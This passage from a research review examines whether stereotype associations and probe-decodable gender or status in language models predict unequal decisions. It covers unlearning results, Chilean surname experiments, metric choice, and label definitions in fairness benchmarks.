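Unlearning removed 85% to 93% of the association gap but only 4% to 11% of the equalized-odds gap for employment and income. The credit results varied much more, perhaps because that dataset is small, and the gap for Llama almost doubled. Across all three fairness metrics and both ways of using the models, 47 of 54 gaps shrank. These results suggest that associations contribute a little to unequal decisions, but that most of the inequality comes from other sources, such as the task's training data.

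The comparison is with the original models, not with models retrained on unrelated text, so some of the improvement may come from retraining in general. Arzaghi and colleagues did not measure decodability, but their example income prompt gives the model the person's sex directly, so the improvement probably does not depend on gender becoming undecodable.

### Strong associations without unequal decisions

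*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested eight current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on Chilean surnames, some of which are common in Santiago's elite neighbourhoods. To measure association, Abdullah X had each model divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school for a person with a given surname. The models then scored applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared under different surnames with the same qualifications.

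Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones, a significant difference in seven of the eight models. They also scored higher than rare surnames in all eight, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the difference. Yet the scores for applicants hardly differed, and in five models the effect was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Gemini had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its decisions differed by −0.01 score points.

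Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. The models' decisions also showed little difference for associations to explain. The near-zero decision effects are therefore more informative than the correlation. Both measures again come from outputs, and Abdullah X did not examine whether a probe could read status from the models' representations.

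Even the association depended on whether the models had to infer a status. The forced version of the question measures what a model can infer, while the optional version, which lets it answer that a surname is not enough to infer status, measures which inferences it will state. In the optional version, Gemini still inferred status for every elite surname, while DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.7 Max and both GPT-5.4 models always declined.

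### Why some settings show a link

The link between association scores and bias on a task is strongest when both measure nearly the same thing. WinoBias and a matched version of WEAT both test whether a model associates "he" with "physician". A job application adds qualifications that a model can use instead of the stereotype. Sivakumar and colleagues found much less bias when the sentence itself provided such evidence. With a simple prompt, the average bias of Llama 3 8B was 48.7 points on sentences that the grammar leaves ambiguous and 7.3 points on those that the grammar resolves.

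The correlation between probing accuracy and a bias metric also depends on what is compared. Embeddings that researchers have deliberately made more or less stereotyped differ widely in both measures, which favours a high correlation. Ordinary models differ in size, training data and much else, which can hide a modest effect. A correlation across occupations within one model avoids that problem, but it doesn't show how models compare with each other.

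A null result for decisions also holds only for the prompts that produced it. Gaps can appear when the prompt changes, as they did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. Abdullah X removed the explicit scoring weights in one variant and found no significant effect of elite surnames after correcting for multiple tests, but the budget ran out before a planned test in English.

### The size of the gaps and their pattern

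The choice of output metric can reverse a conclusion as well. The sum of the TPR gaps measures their size, while their correlation with the share of women in each occupation measures only whether they follow the stereotype. Suppose two models have these TPR gaps, in percentage points:

| Share of women in the occupation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +2 | +10 |
| 60% | +0.5 | −10 |
| 40% | −0.5 | −10 |
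| 10% | −2 | +10 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 5 | 40 |
| Correlation with share of women | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In Model A, the gaps between women and men follow the stereotype perfectly but are very small. Model B's gaps are eight times as large and show no stereotypical pattern. A probe score that predicted how closely the gaps follow the stereotype could not also predict their size, and Orgad and colleagues found that compression tracked some bias metrics much better than others.

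The composition of the test data can also change the sign of a metric. Orgad and Belinkov trained a model on the original biographies and tested it on the original test data and on a version with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the TPR gaps and the share of women fell only from 0.78 to 0.75, but the correlation for precision gaps went from 0.71 to −0.89.

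Balancing the test data can change a model's precision without changing its true positive rates. Suppose a model recognises 90% of female nurses and 70% of male nurses, and wrongly labels 5% of other women and 1% of other men as nurses. The test data contain 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses, and 1,000 women and 1,000 men in other occupations. Precision is 94% for women (810 of 860 people labelled as nurses) and 88% for men (70 of 80). If researchers discard 800 of the female nurses to balance the data, precision for women falls to 64% (90 of 140), while precision for men stays the same. The model has not changed, and its true positive rates are still 90% and 70%.

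Such choices are easy to overlook because few studies report many metrics. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias. About a third reported only intrinsic metrics, and most of the others used three extrinsic metrics or fewer. Since fairness criteria can conflict when base rates differ, a study that reports only one does not show how the others changed.

### Which gender the label records

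A probe learns to predict a person's gender on Bias in Bios but an occupation's gender stereotype on WinoBias. In the biography of a female surgeon, the person's label is "woman" but the occupation's label is "man".

If a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, a person's gender is unrelated to the gender stereotypically associated with their occupation. A probe could predict one perfectly from a representation that contains no information about the other. Deleting the person's gender would not remove the stereotype of surgeons as men, and the model could still interpret "she" if only the stereotype were deleted. Only the stereotype is an association in the sense used above, which is a reason not to treat the closer link in coreference resolution as evidence about decoding a person's gender.

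Labels for other attributes have similar problems. Katô and Miyao assigned tweets to racial groups with a model that recognises dialects, so their label describes how a tweet is written, not the race of its author. In Cabello and colleagues' terms, a gap between these groups of tweets is closer to a difference between users than a gap between sentences about women and men is. However, many Black users do not write in the dialect the model associates with them.

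Binary gender labels leave some people out of both the probe and the bias metric. A model could misclassify every biography that uses "they" for its subject and still have a TPR gap of zero, because the formula compares only women and men. Adding a third label is not always simple because, as Sivakumar and colleagues point out, "they" in a WinoBias sentence could refer to one person or to both. Orgad and Belinkov expect research on non-binary genders to need new methods, though they list two coreference datasets, MAP and GICoref, that already go beyond comparing women and men.
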